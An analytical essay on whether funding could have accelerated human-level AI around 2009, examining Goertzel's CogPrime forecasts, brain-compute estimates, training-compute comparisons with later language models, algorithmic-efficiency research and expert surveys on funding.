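In McCarthy's terms, Goertzel believed the Einsteins had finished their work and the rest would cost far less than 0.3 of a Manhattan Project. He had some reason to think things had changed since the 1970s. The IIIM article claims that cognitive science and neuroscience had taught researchers a lot about the architecture a human-like mind requires. But McCarthy could reasonably have replied that an idea was still missing, because the article also claims that the main missing ingredient was cognitive synergy, which nobody had yet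 achieved in the right way.

Despite their disagreement, both men could recommend a larger budget, since paying more people to look for a breakthrough can raise the chance of finding one. But if McCarthy was right, a funder could not expect results by a set date, because nobody can schedule the insight that everything else depends on.

### Why there was little to show

When about 40% of CogPrime had been built, Goertzel warned that 40% of a brain does not yield 40% of its function. Goertzel and Wigmore used this point to explain why progress towards AGI is so hard to measure. In their simplified example, a mind has ten critical components. All ten together give human-level intelligence, eight give a badly impaired system, and six or seven may give a system that can hardly do anything.

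Counting pairs of components shows how this could happen. The calculation is not theirs, and it assumes that a system's abilities come from components working together in pairs. Ten components form 45 pairs, eight form 28 and four form six, so a system with 40% of its components has about 13% of its possible pairs. If the useful combinations involve three components, it has 4 out of 120, or about 3%.

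Goertzel and Wigmore added a stronger hypothesis, which they called "tricky cognitive synergy". They supposed that for any particular task, some simpler, narrow program does better than the incomplete AGI. Components that have to work with many others need extra flexibility, which makes them more complicated and harder to build. The unfinished system has this added complexity but doesn't yet get much benefit from the flexibility. Narrow programs would therefore do better than a partial AGI on any test it could take.

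They listed tests that some researchers had proposed, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, or learning an arbitrary video game from experience. For each test, some AGI researchers think it captures the whole problem, while others think a specialised program could pass it with a trick. The practical conclusion was that developers "shouldn't worry all that much" about impressive intermediate results. Voss explained his own difficulties similarly, saying that demonstrations don't impress people until an AGI is nearly complete.

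The two authors were open about having a stake in the matter. They insisted they weren't trying to avoid tests, said they had proved nothing, and wrote that they would love a rigorous measure to show sceptics and funders. Some readers suggested measures. Loosemore wanted to see a record of how a system had learned its skills, as well as the skills themselves. Goertzel replied that somebody could program in the final abilities and then have the machine reveal them gradually.

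Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, liked the comparison with the brain and agreed that planning depends on many processes working together. But he also said that brain injuries let researchers separate self-control and decision-making into many distinct parts. This makes the comparison less helpful to Goertzel than it first appears, because damaged brains often keep some abilities and lose others. The value of two-thirds of a brain therefore depends a lot on which parts remain.

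Progress toward AGI was hard to measure, as Goertzel claimed. Goertzel (2014) still found measures of partial progress more controversial than tests for the finished product. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, began with the complaint that there was no clear framework for measuring it. By then, however, AI systems were producing many impressive results well before anyone agreed that they amounted to AGI. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a general system must look feeble until it is almost finished, although the idea could still be true of a design like CogPrime.

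### The AGI Sputnik

If Goertzel's theory was right, a good design and a hopeless one would look much the same at 40% complete. We can see what this does to a potential funder with Bayes' rule, which tells us how much to change a belief when evidence comes in:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the design works) / P(evidence if it does not)

The evidence is that the project has produced no impressive demonstration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of seeing no such demonstration is 90% if the design works and 100% if it doesn't. An enthusiast who starts out 80% confident that the design works drops only to 78%, and an investor who starts at 5% drops to about 4.5%. Another year without an impressive demonstration will not bring them much closer together.

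So under the theory, disappointing results didn't count against the design, but its supporters also lost the usual means of persuading people. Goertzel said that investors could ask an AI expert at the local university, who would probably say that human-level AI was centuries off. Or they could read Kurzweil, find the date 2029, and decide to start thinking about it in about 2025. They wouldn't read a 900-page book on CogPrime, he said, and his conference papers were too short for anyone to evaluate the design seriously.

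He hoped an "AGI Sputnik" would break this deadlock. The Soviet satellite of 1957 made the world take space flight seriously, and he thought an AGI equivalent could bring money to several rival projects as well as to OpenCog. His best hope was to use his small budget to develop an animated baby in a virtual world far enough to astonish people.

Space flight offered a clear and simple early success. Sputnik could do very little compared with a crewed spacecraft, but it was plainly in orbit, and radio amateurs could pick up its signal. If Goertzel and Wigmore were right about tricky synergy, AGI offered nothing similar, because a convincing demonstration would need most of the components and therefore most of the money. A cheaper demonstration might have used a few narrow tricks, but it would have revealed little about whether the design worked.

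Less spectacular evidence might have been available, and a billionaire's technical adviser might have taken it seriously even though it would not have amazed the billionaire. Cognitive synergy implies that the components help one another, and a researcher can test that in an unfinished system by switching one off. If the reasoner needs a hundred times as many steps without the attention process, the two are working together as intended. If the benefit grows as the team adds components, the case for finishing the system gets stronger. Goertzel pointed out in reply to Michael that it is easy to look inside an AGI system, make a small change and see the effect, and in 2017 he hoped his formal model would help evaluate how much synergy a given design allows.

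### The argument from attitude

Goertzel also used an argument that does not depend on any design. In 1939 George Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics class and copied down two problems from the blackboard. He thought they were homework and solved them, then learned that they were famous unsolved problems. The moral is that people may fail at a task because they believe it is too hard. The Manhattan Project, which built an atomic bomb in a few years, is supposed to show what happens when a society commits itself to a goal.

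The Dantzig story does support the modest conclusion that if most researchers avoid a problem because they assume it is hopeless, the lack of progress on it is poor evidence that it is hopeless. That is a fair reply to the expert who says AGI is centuries away because nobody is making progress.

Dantzig's success doesn't show that AGI could be solved too. We know about him because he succeeded, and students who unknowingly attempt unsolved problems and fail don't become famous for it. His problems also turned out to be solvable by one person using the mathematics of the day. Goertzel and his critics disagreed about whether AGI could be achieved with the ideas that existed then.

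Earlier AI researchers had also been confident enough to try, and several of them had good funding. Muehlhauser quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec as saying that McCarthy himself founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would bring about an explosion in science by 1978, at a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Even in 1972, 27% of the 67 British and American computer scientists in one survey expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within twenty years.

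The Manhattan Project is better evidence for the value of concentrated effort, but physicists had already discovered nuclear fission when it began, and they had enough theory to calculate roughly what a bomb would require. The project shows how quickly money and organisation can turn such knowledge into a working device. It isn't evidence that AGI researchers had comparable knowledge. McCarthy, who measured the funding needed in Manhattan Projects, thought that breakthroughs by scientists of Einstein's calibre had to come first.

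## Were the computers of the time enough?

The AGI researchers mostly thought that computers fast enough to run a human-level AI already existed. Arel said that a "modest cluster of servers" would be enough. Goertzel thought the server farms of Google or Amazon might be enough, and that software was the main problem. Voss thought that 10^17 calculations a second, an estimate he attributed to Kurzweil, was far more than human-level AI needs.

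These answers imply very different costs. Each budget the forecasters proposed could have paid for a modest cluster, but not for Google's server farms. Goertzel's 2010 plan left about $700,000 a year for hardware and an office after salaries. If his design had needed a server farm, only a company that already owned one could have funded the work.

Nobody could measure how much computing power a human-level AI program would need, because none existed yet. The best anyone could do was compare computers with the brain.

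### How fast is a brain?

Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves about as quickly as researchers get faster machines. A vision program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) and a road at 100 MIPS. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, but above 100 MIPS, programs that learned from examples did better.

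This gave Moravec an explanation for AI's slow progress. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that the computers available for AI and robotics became far cheaper after the 1970s but stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990. A field limited by slow computers could easily look as if it lacked ideas. But researchers were also improving their methods during the 1990s, so his examples can't separate the effect of faster computers from that of better methods.

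He estimated the brain's speed from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion, which robot vision programs also do, and it handles about ten images a second of a million points each. A program needs about 100 instructions per point, so matching the retina takes

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which put his estimate for the brain at 10^14. He checked this against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is loose because nobody knew the true fraction.

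Scaling up from the retina assumes that the rest of the brain does similar work with similar efficiency. The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement — how soon?*, a post from about 2009, points out that the retina is probably highly optimised and doesn't learn. The post treats Moravec's figure as a reasonable upper bound and guesses that human-level thought needs between 10^13 and 10^14 operations a second.

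Kurzweil's estimates were higher. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he gave 10^16 calculations a second for a functional equivalent of all the brain's regions. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he gave 2×10^16 and described a hundred trillion connections all computing at once, which works out at about 200 calculations per connection each second. Both figures are below the 10^17 that Voss rejected. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the 2005 book gives 10^17 as the computing that $1,000 would buy in the early 2030s. The book also reports estimates for the brain as low as 10^14, so Voss may have disagreed with Kurzweil less than he thought.

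### Why the dates were so late

If matching a brain takes only 10^14 operations a second, the largest computers were fast enough before 2009. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and that their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough. But he didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars, scientists needed them for physical simulations, and plenty of people could already do what a human-like machine would do. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense in the 2020s, when the hardware for one would cost about $1,000.

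Kurzweil also based his date on the power of a $1,000 computer, which he expected to reach 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020. He said the controversy had moved to the algorithms, and allowed until 2029 for the software.

So both men's hardware dates were predictions of when brain-like speed would become cheap. A funder willing to pay for an expensive machine could have had that speed earlier, which supports the AGI researchers' side of the argument. The Foresight post put the price of computing with graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, at about $2,500 per trillion operations a second. At that price, a brain-level machine would have cost between $25,000 and $250,000. If Moravec's figure was right, Arel's modest cluster was about the right size.

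However, a machine that is fast enough to run a mind may be far too slow to train one. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, and then copy the results. A child learns with the brain it already has, but takes years. Twenty years is about 6.3×10^8 seconds. In that time, a brain doing 10^14 operations a second performs about 6×10^22 operations, and one doing 10^16 performs about 6×10^24. This calculation is not Moravec's or Kurzweil's, and it leaves out what evolution had built into the brain before birth.

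### The fastest computer of 2008

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, allows a comparison with later AI systems. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was the world's fastest computer from June 2008 to June 2009, with a speed of 1.026×10^15 operations a second (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*). *No Surprise* (Ferguson, 2008) gives its cost as $100 million, and *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (Jackson and Jackson, 2008) gives it as around $130 million. It was used mainly to simulate nuclear reactions, much as Moravec had predicted for machines of this kind.

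If Roadrunner had worked on nothing but AI for a year, it would have done

1.026×10^15 × 3.16×10^7 seconds ≈ 3.2×10^22 FLOP

The table shows how long it would have needed to do the arithmetic for training three later language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on Roadrunner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 3×10^23 | 9 years |
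| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2×10^25 | 620 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5×10^26 | 15,000 years |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Grok 4's training run is the largest for which it has published an estimate. Companies often keep these numbers secret, and Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels several of its own entries speculative. An error of a factor of two or three would make little difference to the comparison.

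The table slightly underrates Roadrunner. OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* gives its speed for double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits. Neural networks can learn with fewer digits, and chips usually work faster that way, but lower precision would not have cut the time from 620 years to ten.

A large training run doesn't guarantee a human-level system. GPT-4 was not generally regarded as human-level AI, and a year after its release IBM's explainer still described AGI as hypothetical. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes Grok 4 as having had more training than its rivals without being markedly better than smaller models.

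### What $10 million a year would have bought

The most Goertzel ever proposed for a laboratory was ten million dollars a year. The Foresight price can be used to estimate how much computing that would have bought, but it is a single price from one post, and the calculation does not appear in the post.

At $2,500 per trillion operations a second, $10 million buys 4×10^15 operations a second. Suppose that the team spends the same amount at the same price every year for ten years, and every machine keeps running until the end. The first year's machines run for ten years, the next year's for nine, and so on, which adds up to 55 machine-years:

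4×10^15 × 3.16×10^7 × 55 ≈ 7×10^24 FLOP

Programs rarely run at a chip's full advertised speed. If the team managed a third of it, the total would be about 2.3×10^24 operations, nearly eight times the training compute of GPT-3 and about a ninth of GPT-4's.

This estimate is generous because it leaves no money for staff or electricity and assumes that a decade of computing goes into a single attempt. Paying Goertzel's 33 people at his 2010 salaries would reduce the total to about 1.3×10^24 FLOP. His actual request was much smaller. If he had spent the whole $700,000 a year on GPUs and nothing on an office, he would have had about 4×10^22 FLOP after five years, a seventh of the amount used to train GPT-3.

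Hardware kept improving after 2009, so fixing the price at its 2009 level makes the estimate too low. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a rate at which computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If that rate applied from 2009, $10 million a year would have bought about 6×10^24 FLOP over the decade, or a third of GPT-4's training compute.

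A funder would have needed about $5 billion worth of GPUs at 2009 prices to train GPT-4 within a year. A large company or a government could have afforded that, and it is far less than the trillions in Goertzel's retelling of his 2006 talk. But it is far more than any of the laboratory budgets, so whether the hardware existed depends heavily on which of his funding conditions we use.

### Would a different design have needed less?

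The AGI researchers could fairly reply that these comparisons apply only to the approach the field later took. CogPrime was not a language model, and Goertzel designed its parts so that each would reduce the computation the others needed. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, twenty years of human learning takes about 6×10^22 operations, or two years on Roadrunner. A design that needed as little computation to learn as a person does, and began with as much built in, would have fitted comfortably within a budget of $10 million a year.

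Nobody has built such a design, so we can't measure how much computing it would need, but researchers have estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing the same results take as methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Its data covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Over that period, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000.

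At that rate, better methods would close the ninefold gap between the $100 million budget and GPT-4 in 26 months. But GPT-4 already used the methods of the early 2020s, so a team that started in 2009 would have needed, by 2019, methods that the whole field was on course to have in about 2025. With only the hardware in Goertzel's 2010 budget, the gap is about 450-fold, and closing it would take about six years of progress beyond GPT-4.

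The estimated rate is very uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, gives a best guess of around 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He also accepts that Parker Whitfill's criticism of his earlier estimate may be "quite a devastating rebuttal". The 2024 model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times lower.

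A high rate of improvement in methods would support the AGI researchers by showing that the computing needed for a given ability isn't fixed, so the figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 can't be used to estimate the minimum. But it would also weaken their case, because the methods of 2009 would have needed far more computing than later ones. If methods improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, someone using the methods of 2012 would have needed 22,000 times as much computing for the same result. In that case the team most needed better methods, which Goertzel believed he already had.

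Ho notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, did substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice exam, although both used the same amount of training compute. In 2009, $10 million a year could have paid for that much compute.

Some of the savings in small models depend on larger models, though. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed only 3% of the computing used to train it. Developers have to train the larger model first, and in 2009 no comparable model existed.

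The savings have also been largest for abilities that are no longer new. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computing needed to reach modest capability fell by factors of up to 8,000. At the frontier, where developers were attempting what no earlier model could do, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold and accounted for most of the progress. Algorithmic improvements shared by all developers contributed a factor of 7.5. Human-level AI would have been at the frontier, so the 2009 team could not have counted on the larger savings.

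### Do the savings appear only at large scale?

If the best methods save computing only in very large training runs, a team with small machines gains little from inventing them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models and removing one improvement at a time. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two each, and all of them combined reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Adding estimates from the literature for other improvements still left the total for small models under 100, far below 22,000.

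They found that most of the missing gain came from one design change, the Transformer. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and it replaced an older type of network called the LSTM in language models. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. By Ho's reading of their results, it needed 6.3 times less computing than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trend to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, and estimated that all the improvements together produced a 3,360-fold gain. The move to early Transformers accounted for a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a later correction to how developers divided computing between larger models and more text, contributed another factor of 3.7. These two changes made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, which is less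 than a decade of hardware progress.

This would have hurt a team with a few servers, but not necessarily a well-funded one. A year on Roadrunner would have provided 3.2×10^22 FLOP, more than the level at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate these large gains. A modest cluster costing $250,000, the Foresight post's upper figure, would have done about 10^21 FLOP in a year at a third of its advertised speed, enough to get a good part of the Transformer's advantage.

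However, Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so extending them to the largest training runs means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The result also depends heavily on the details, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total of 6,930 from the same research, about twice the current figure.

Many estimates of algorithmic efficiency include the effects of better training data. Patel and Han separated the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) by combining model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. In training runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7. In principle, a small team could have used the better data. But Patel and Han think the newer designs were valuable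 mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which wouldn't have helped anyone who couldn't afford such runs.

### How much computing did it take to find the better methods?

A team that lacked the right method in 2009 would have had to find it through experiments. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the experiments in each original paper used. Half of the innovations needed no more computing than training GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3. A quarter needed a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

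The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. Roadrunner could have done that much arithmetic in eleven hours, and the $250,000 cluster in about two weeks. A researcher could have noticed that the design was promising from a much smaller training run. At 3×10^16 FLOP, the Transformer was already 26 times as efficient as the LSTM, and a run of that size would have taken about a day on $2,500 worth of hardware. Lack of computing power therefore can't fully explain why nobody had found the Transformer by 2009.

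Limited computing power might explain why other methods were absent. The research behind Chinchilla scaling took about 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken Roadrunner more than three years. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that innovations that help large models either did nothing for a small one or made it slightly worse. A laboratory with only small machines would have had good reason to discard them.

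Barnett's totals also understate the computing that the discoveries required, because they leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each discovery, and much of the later work that confirmed a method at larger scale. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of computing, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. That could mean that the easy discoveries came first, or that researchers used the machines they had. Barnett suspects that they would have used less computing if it had been scarce. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether algorithms would have improved more slowly if huge data centres had not been built. Past data cannot settle this directly, because computing and algorithms improved together.

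On this evidence, the hardware premise was reasonable as a claim about research. By 2009 a few million dollars could buy enough computing to test many of the ideas that later mattered, and Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power made a human-level machine look affordable. The premise was much weaker as a promise that a particular design would deliver human-level AI. Only one approach has since produced broadly capable systems, and $10 million a year spent on it would have bought something between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at best, even for a team that had the methods of the 2020s. A less expensive design may exist, but a funder in 2009 would have had to accept that without proof.

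## Did other AI researchers agree that money would bring the date forward?

Most of the AGI researchers who answered a survey thought that even enormous funding would help only a little. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the movement's second conference, in Washington in March 2009. Their paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), reports that the experts were sceptical about massive research funding, "especially if it is concentrated in relatively few approaches." Three months after the conference, Ben Goertzel gave his own 80% forecast, which assumed funding of $3 million a year.

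### A hundred billion dollars a year

The questionnaire covered four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as an American third-grader (a child of eight or nine), doing science of Nobel Prize quality, and going beyond human intelligence. For each one, respondents gave a best-guess date and the dates by which they thought it was 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% likely to have been reached. They also said how they thought the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

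AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary of the results, reports that the extra money moved the dates by only a few years. The median dates for AI passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

Goertzel expected much more from much less money. He thought that $3 million a year would give an 80% chance of AGI by 2019. For a rough comparison, which is not in the survey, suppose that $100 billion a year would have brought every date forward by five years. On a straight line between the survey's first two medians, the chance of passing the Turing test rises by two percentage points a year, from 10% in 2020 to 20% in 2025. With the money, the chance by 2020 would have been 20% instead of 10%.

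The comparison is imperfect because a machine might pass some versions of the Turing test without general intelligence. When respondents asked which version the survey meant, the researchers suggested an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. Respondents also disagreed about which milestone would come first. One thought a program could pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing alone. Another expected Nobel-quality science to be easier than the Turing test, in which the machine would have to hide its superior abilities.

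A typing error complicates the funding result further, because some respondents read $1 billion instead of the intended $100 billion. At the $130,000 per employee that Goertzel later budgeted, $1 billion would pay for about 7,700 people for a year and $100 billion for about 770,000. There were far fewer than 7,700 AGI researchers to hire in 2009, so respondents may have treated both figures as more money than anyone could use. But with 21 people and two versions of the question, the survey can't show how much difference the larger sum would have made.

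Eleven of the respondents were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others led research at independent AI organisations or technology companies, or worked for large corporations, and one was a patent attorney. AI Impacts thinks that people at such a conference were probably much more optimistic than average about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were optimistic about how much money would speed it up.

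*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), an article in h+ Magazine, argues that the scepticism was very likely sincere because the sceptics would benefit most from more funding. This is a good argument, but self-interest could also have given some researchers a reason to express scepticism, since a researcher with an unfashionable design might expect most of the $100 billion to go to better-known rivals.

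Researchers outside the movement were even more sceptical about the goal itself. The same article cites a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never, so the second group had no date that money could bring forward.

### Why they expected so little

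Many of the AGI-09 respondents thought that progress required theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated and capable people, who did not need massive funding. One said that AGI "requires more theoretical study than real investment." McCarthy had a similar view, that the Einsteins had to come first. This view is surprising at a conference of AGI researchers, because Goertzel's forecasts assumed that the main theoretical work was done.

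Some respondents thought a flood of money would do harm. Several expected it to slow research because scholars would turn to getting rich and to administration. Another warned that it would corrupt the field and, in the long term, suppress dissenting views. Hall's account of the 1970s, in which politically skilled people redirected AI grants, describes the same danger.

One respondent thought time was another obstacle, because researchers would need to develop the tools for AGI from earlier ones, and even a crash project would have to wait for those tools to mature. Computing power would not have been the main delay at this level of spending. At 2009 prices, $100 billion would have bought about twenty times the GPUs needed to train GPT-4 within a year, if manufacturers could have supplied them, but researchers would still have lacked the methods for using the GPUs.

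Several respondents wanted modest grants for many groups with different approaches rather than a "Manhattan Project" devoted to one approach. Some cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded failure of that kind. Spreading the money could be better when nobody can tell which approach will work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that exactly one of twenty rival designs would work. A crash programme that picks one design has a 5% chance of picking the right one, however much it spends. Giving each of the twenty teams $3 million a year costs $60 million a year and is certain to include the right one.

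This advice was awkward for Goertzel, who was asking investors to back a single design. But a strong majority of respondents thought that designs combining several methods, as his did, were more likely to contribute critically to human-level AGI than any narrow technique. Many other designs also combine methods, so the respondents weren't endorsing CogPrime in particular.

### Would a smaller sum have been different?

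The survey result does not flatly contradict a request for $3 million a year, or about 23 salaries. Someone could believe that those 23 people would make rapid progress if they were paid, and also that a field with almost no trained researchers would waste $100 billion.

The two beliefs are still connected, because anyone with $100 billion a year could give $3 million of it to Goertzel. If his team alone could bring AGI forward by ten years or more, the larger programme should bring it forward by at least as much, unless the money doesn't reach his team or does enough damage elsewhere to cancel the benefit. A respondent who expected the larger programme to bring AGI forward by only a few years must therefore have expected one of these problems or doubted Goertzel's forecast.

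Goertzel and his co-authors reported that many respondents feared the money would not be wisely targeted. This explanation was the most favourable to his request, because it meant the right team could use the money well, even if the people in charge would probably give it to the wrong design. The concern about careerists is also compatible with his forecast, since a company of 33 people could choose its staff carefully. The other objections are harder to reconcile with it. If the theory was missing or the tools were immature, 33 well-chosen people would also have had to wait for progress, or make it themselves on an unpredictable schedule.

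One respondent called the $100 billion "a little rich" in a blog post that shares its title with the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). He took the figure as a way of asking how fast AGI would come if money were almost no obstacle. He thought the right people could develop AGI in ten years for well under $500 million. That sum excluded what others would spend in the meantime on electronics, computer science and narrow AI, so his forecast depended on a great deal of work outside the project.

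He doubted that a government could identify the right people. He estimated that a project that did not know whom to fund would need $2 billion to $4 billion over ten years, at least four times his estimate for one that did, and he thought it would almost certainly succeed. It would start by giving several teams $10 million to $30 million each, then move money towards those with the most promising results.

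His plan depends on recognising promising results early. Goertzel and Wigmore argued that an unfinished AGI may look worse than a narrow program on every test. If they were right, the review after the first few years would tend to move money to teams with impressive narrow programs and away from the teams that the project existed to find. The managers could delay the choice, but funding every team for longer would cost more.

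### What would half the input have done?

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was about the past decade, a period of rapid AI progress that the researchers had seen for themselves. It asked them to imagine that only half as much of an input had been available during that time, and to estimate how much slower progress would have been.

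The five inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least, with data and funding in between. But the differences were modest, and respondents thought all five had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues point out that this counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress.

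Answers about each input varied widely. More people than the researchers expected said that halving an input would have made no difference, or that it would have wiped out all progress. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of them misunderstood the question. A simple model, which is not theirs, shows how extreme the second answer is. If the rate of progress is proportional to an input raised to the power a, halving that input reduces progress by

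1 − (1/2)^a

When a is 1, progress falls by half. When a is 0.5, so that extra input brings diminishing returns, it falls by 29%. No finite value of a gives a 100% loss. A respondent who answered 100% about researcher effort was saying that half the effort would have achieved nothing. That is hard to believe, because the field had made progress with far fewer people.

The ranking is also difficult to interpret because the inputs overlap. Funding pays for researchers, computers and data, and researchers produce the algorithms. Halving the funding would seem to have little effect to someone who imagined the same number of researchers and machines, but a large effect to someone who let those fall too. The imagined cuts may also have been unequal. If the cost of computing fell a hundredfold over ten years, half that fall, measured in orders of magnitude, would be tenfold. Computing would then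 be ten times as expensive at the end of the decade as it really was, which is a much deeper cut than losing half the researchers.

The larger problem for Goertzel's purposes is that the question was about the whole field. An extra $3 million would hardly change total spending on AI, so an estimate of what would have happened with half that total can't show whether his team would have spent the money unusually well.

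### People or computers?

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey that asked more than 500 AI researchers in the United States what limited their own projects. Of the respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, while 52% gave that rating to large amounts of compute and 51% to unique data.

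A question that forced respondents to choose is more informative than their separate ratings of each factor, because few people would call talent unimportant to their best work. If the budget of their current or most recent project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy computing, and a similar share would collect or clean data. The hiring figure combines two of the available answers, which makes talent look somewhat stronger, but hiring is still well ahead.

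They also abandoned or rejected projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute, and researchers who already used a lot of it were more worried about running short.

Respondents answered differently when Gelles and colleagues asked about the field as a whole. The table shows the percentage who strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress in the past decade, or would drive it in the next.

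| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents ranked compute first as a driver of progress over the past decade, as in the survey by Grace and colleagues, yet most would spend extra money on people. The two views are compatible. When chips improve, every laboratory gets more computing for the same money, so cheaper hardware can advance the whole field even if no single project is short of it. Each project still has to hire its own good programmers. By this standard, Goertzel's budget, which put most of the money into salaries, looks sensible.

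However, money quickly solves a shortage of talent when suitable people are available but a laboratory can't afford them. When there are too few such people, laboratories with more money mostly bid against one another. Goertzel faced some of both problems, since he could not pay his team and few people had the experience he wanted.

Gelles and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee in which most experts predicted that unlimited compute would increase the rate of progress by 50% or more. At a 50% higher rate, the 31 years from the AGI-09 survey to its median date of 2040 would shrink to about 21. This calculation combines two different groups of experts and is only illustrative, but the ten-year reduction is much larger than the few years that AGI-09 respondents expected from $100 billion a year.

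### How much can opinion about inputs establish?

Researchers can report reliably on what held up their own projects, which they saw firsthand, but they are less reliable when they estimate how a whole decade would have gone with different inputs. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warn that AI experts may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect the field, and funding is one such factor.

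Estimates of when AGI will arrive are weaker still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, which makes it hard to know how far to trust their probabilities. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a great deal. In the 2023 survey, some respondents gave the probability that machines would outperform people at every task by certain years, and others gave the years by which that would reach certain probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17.

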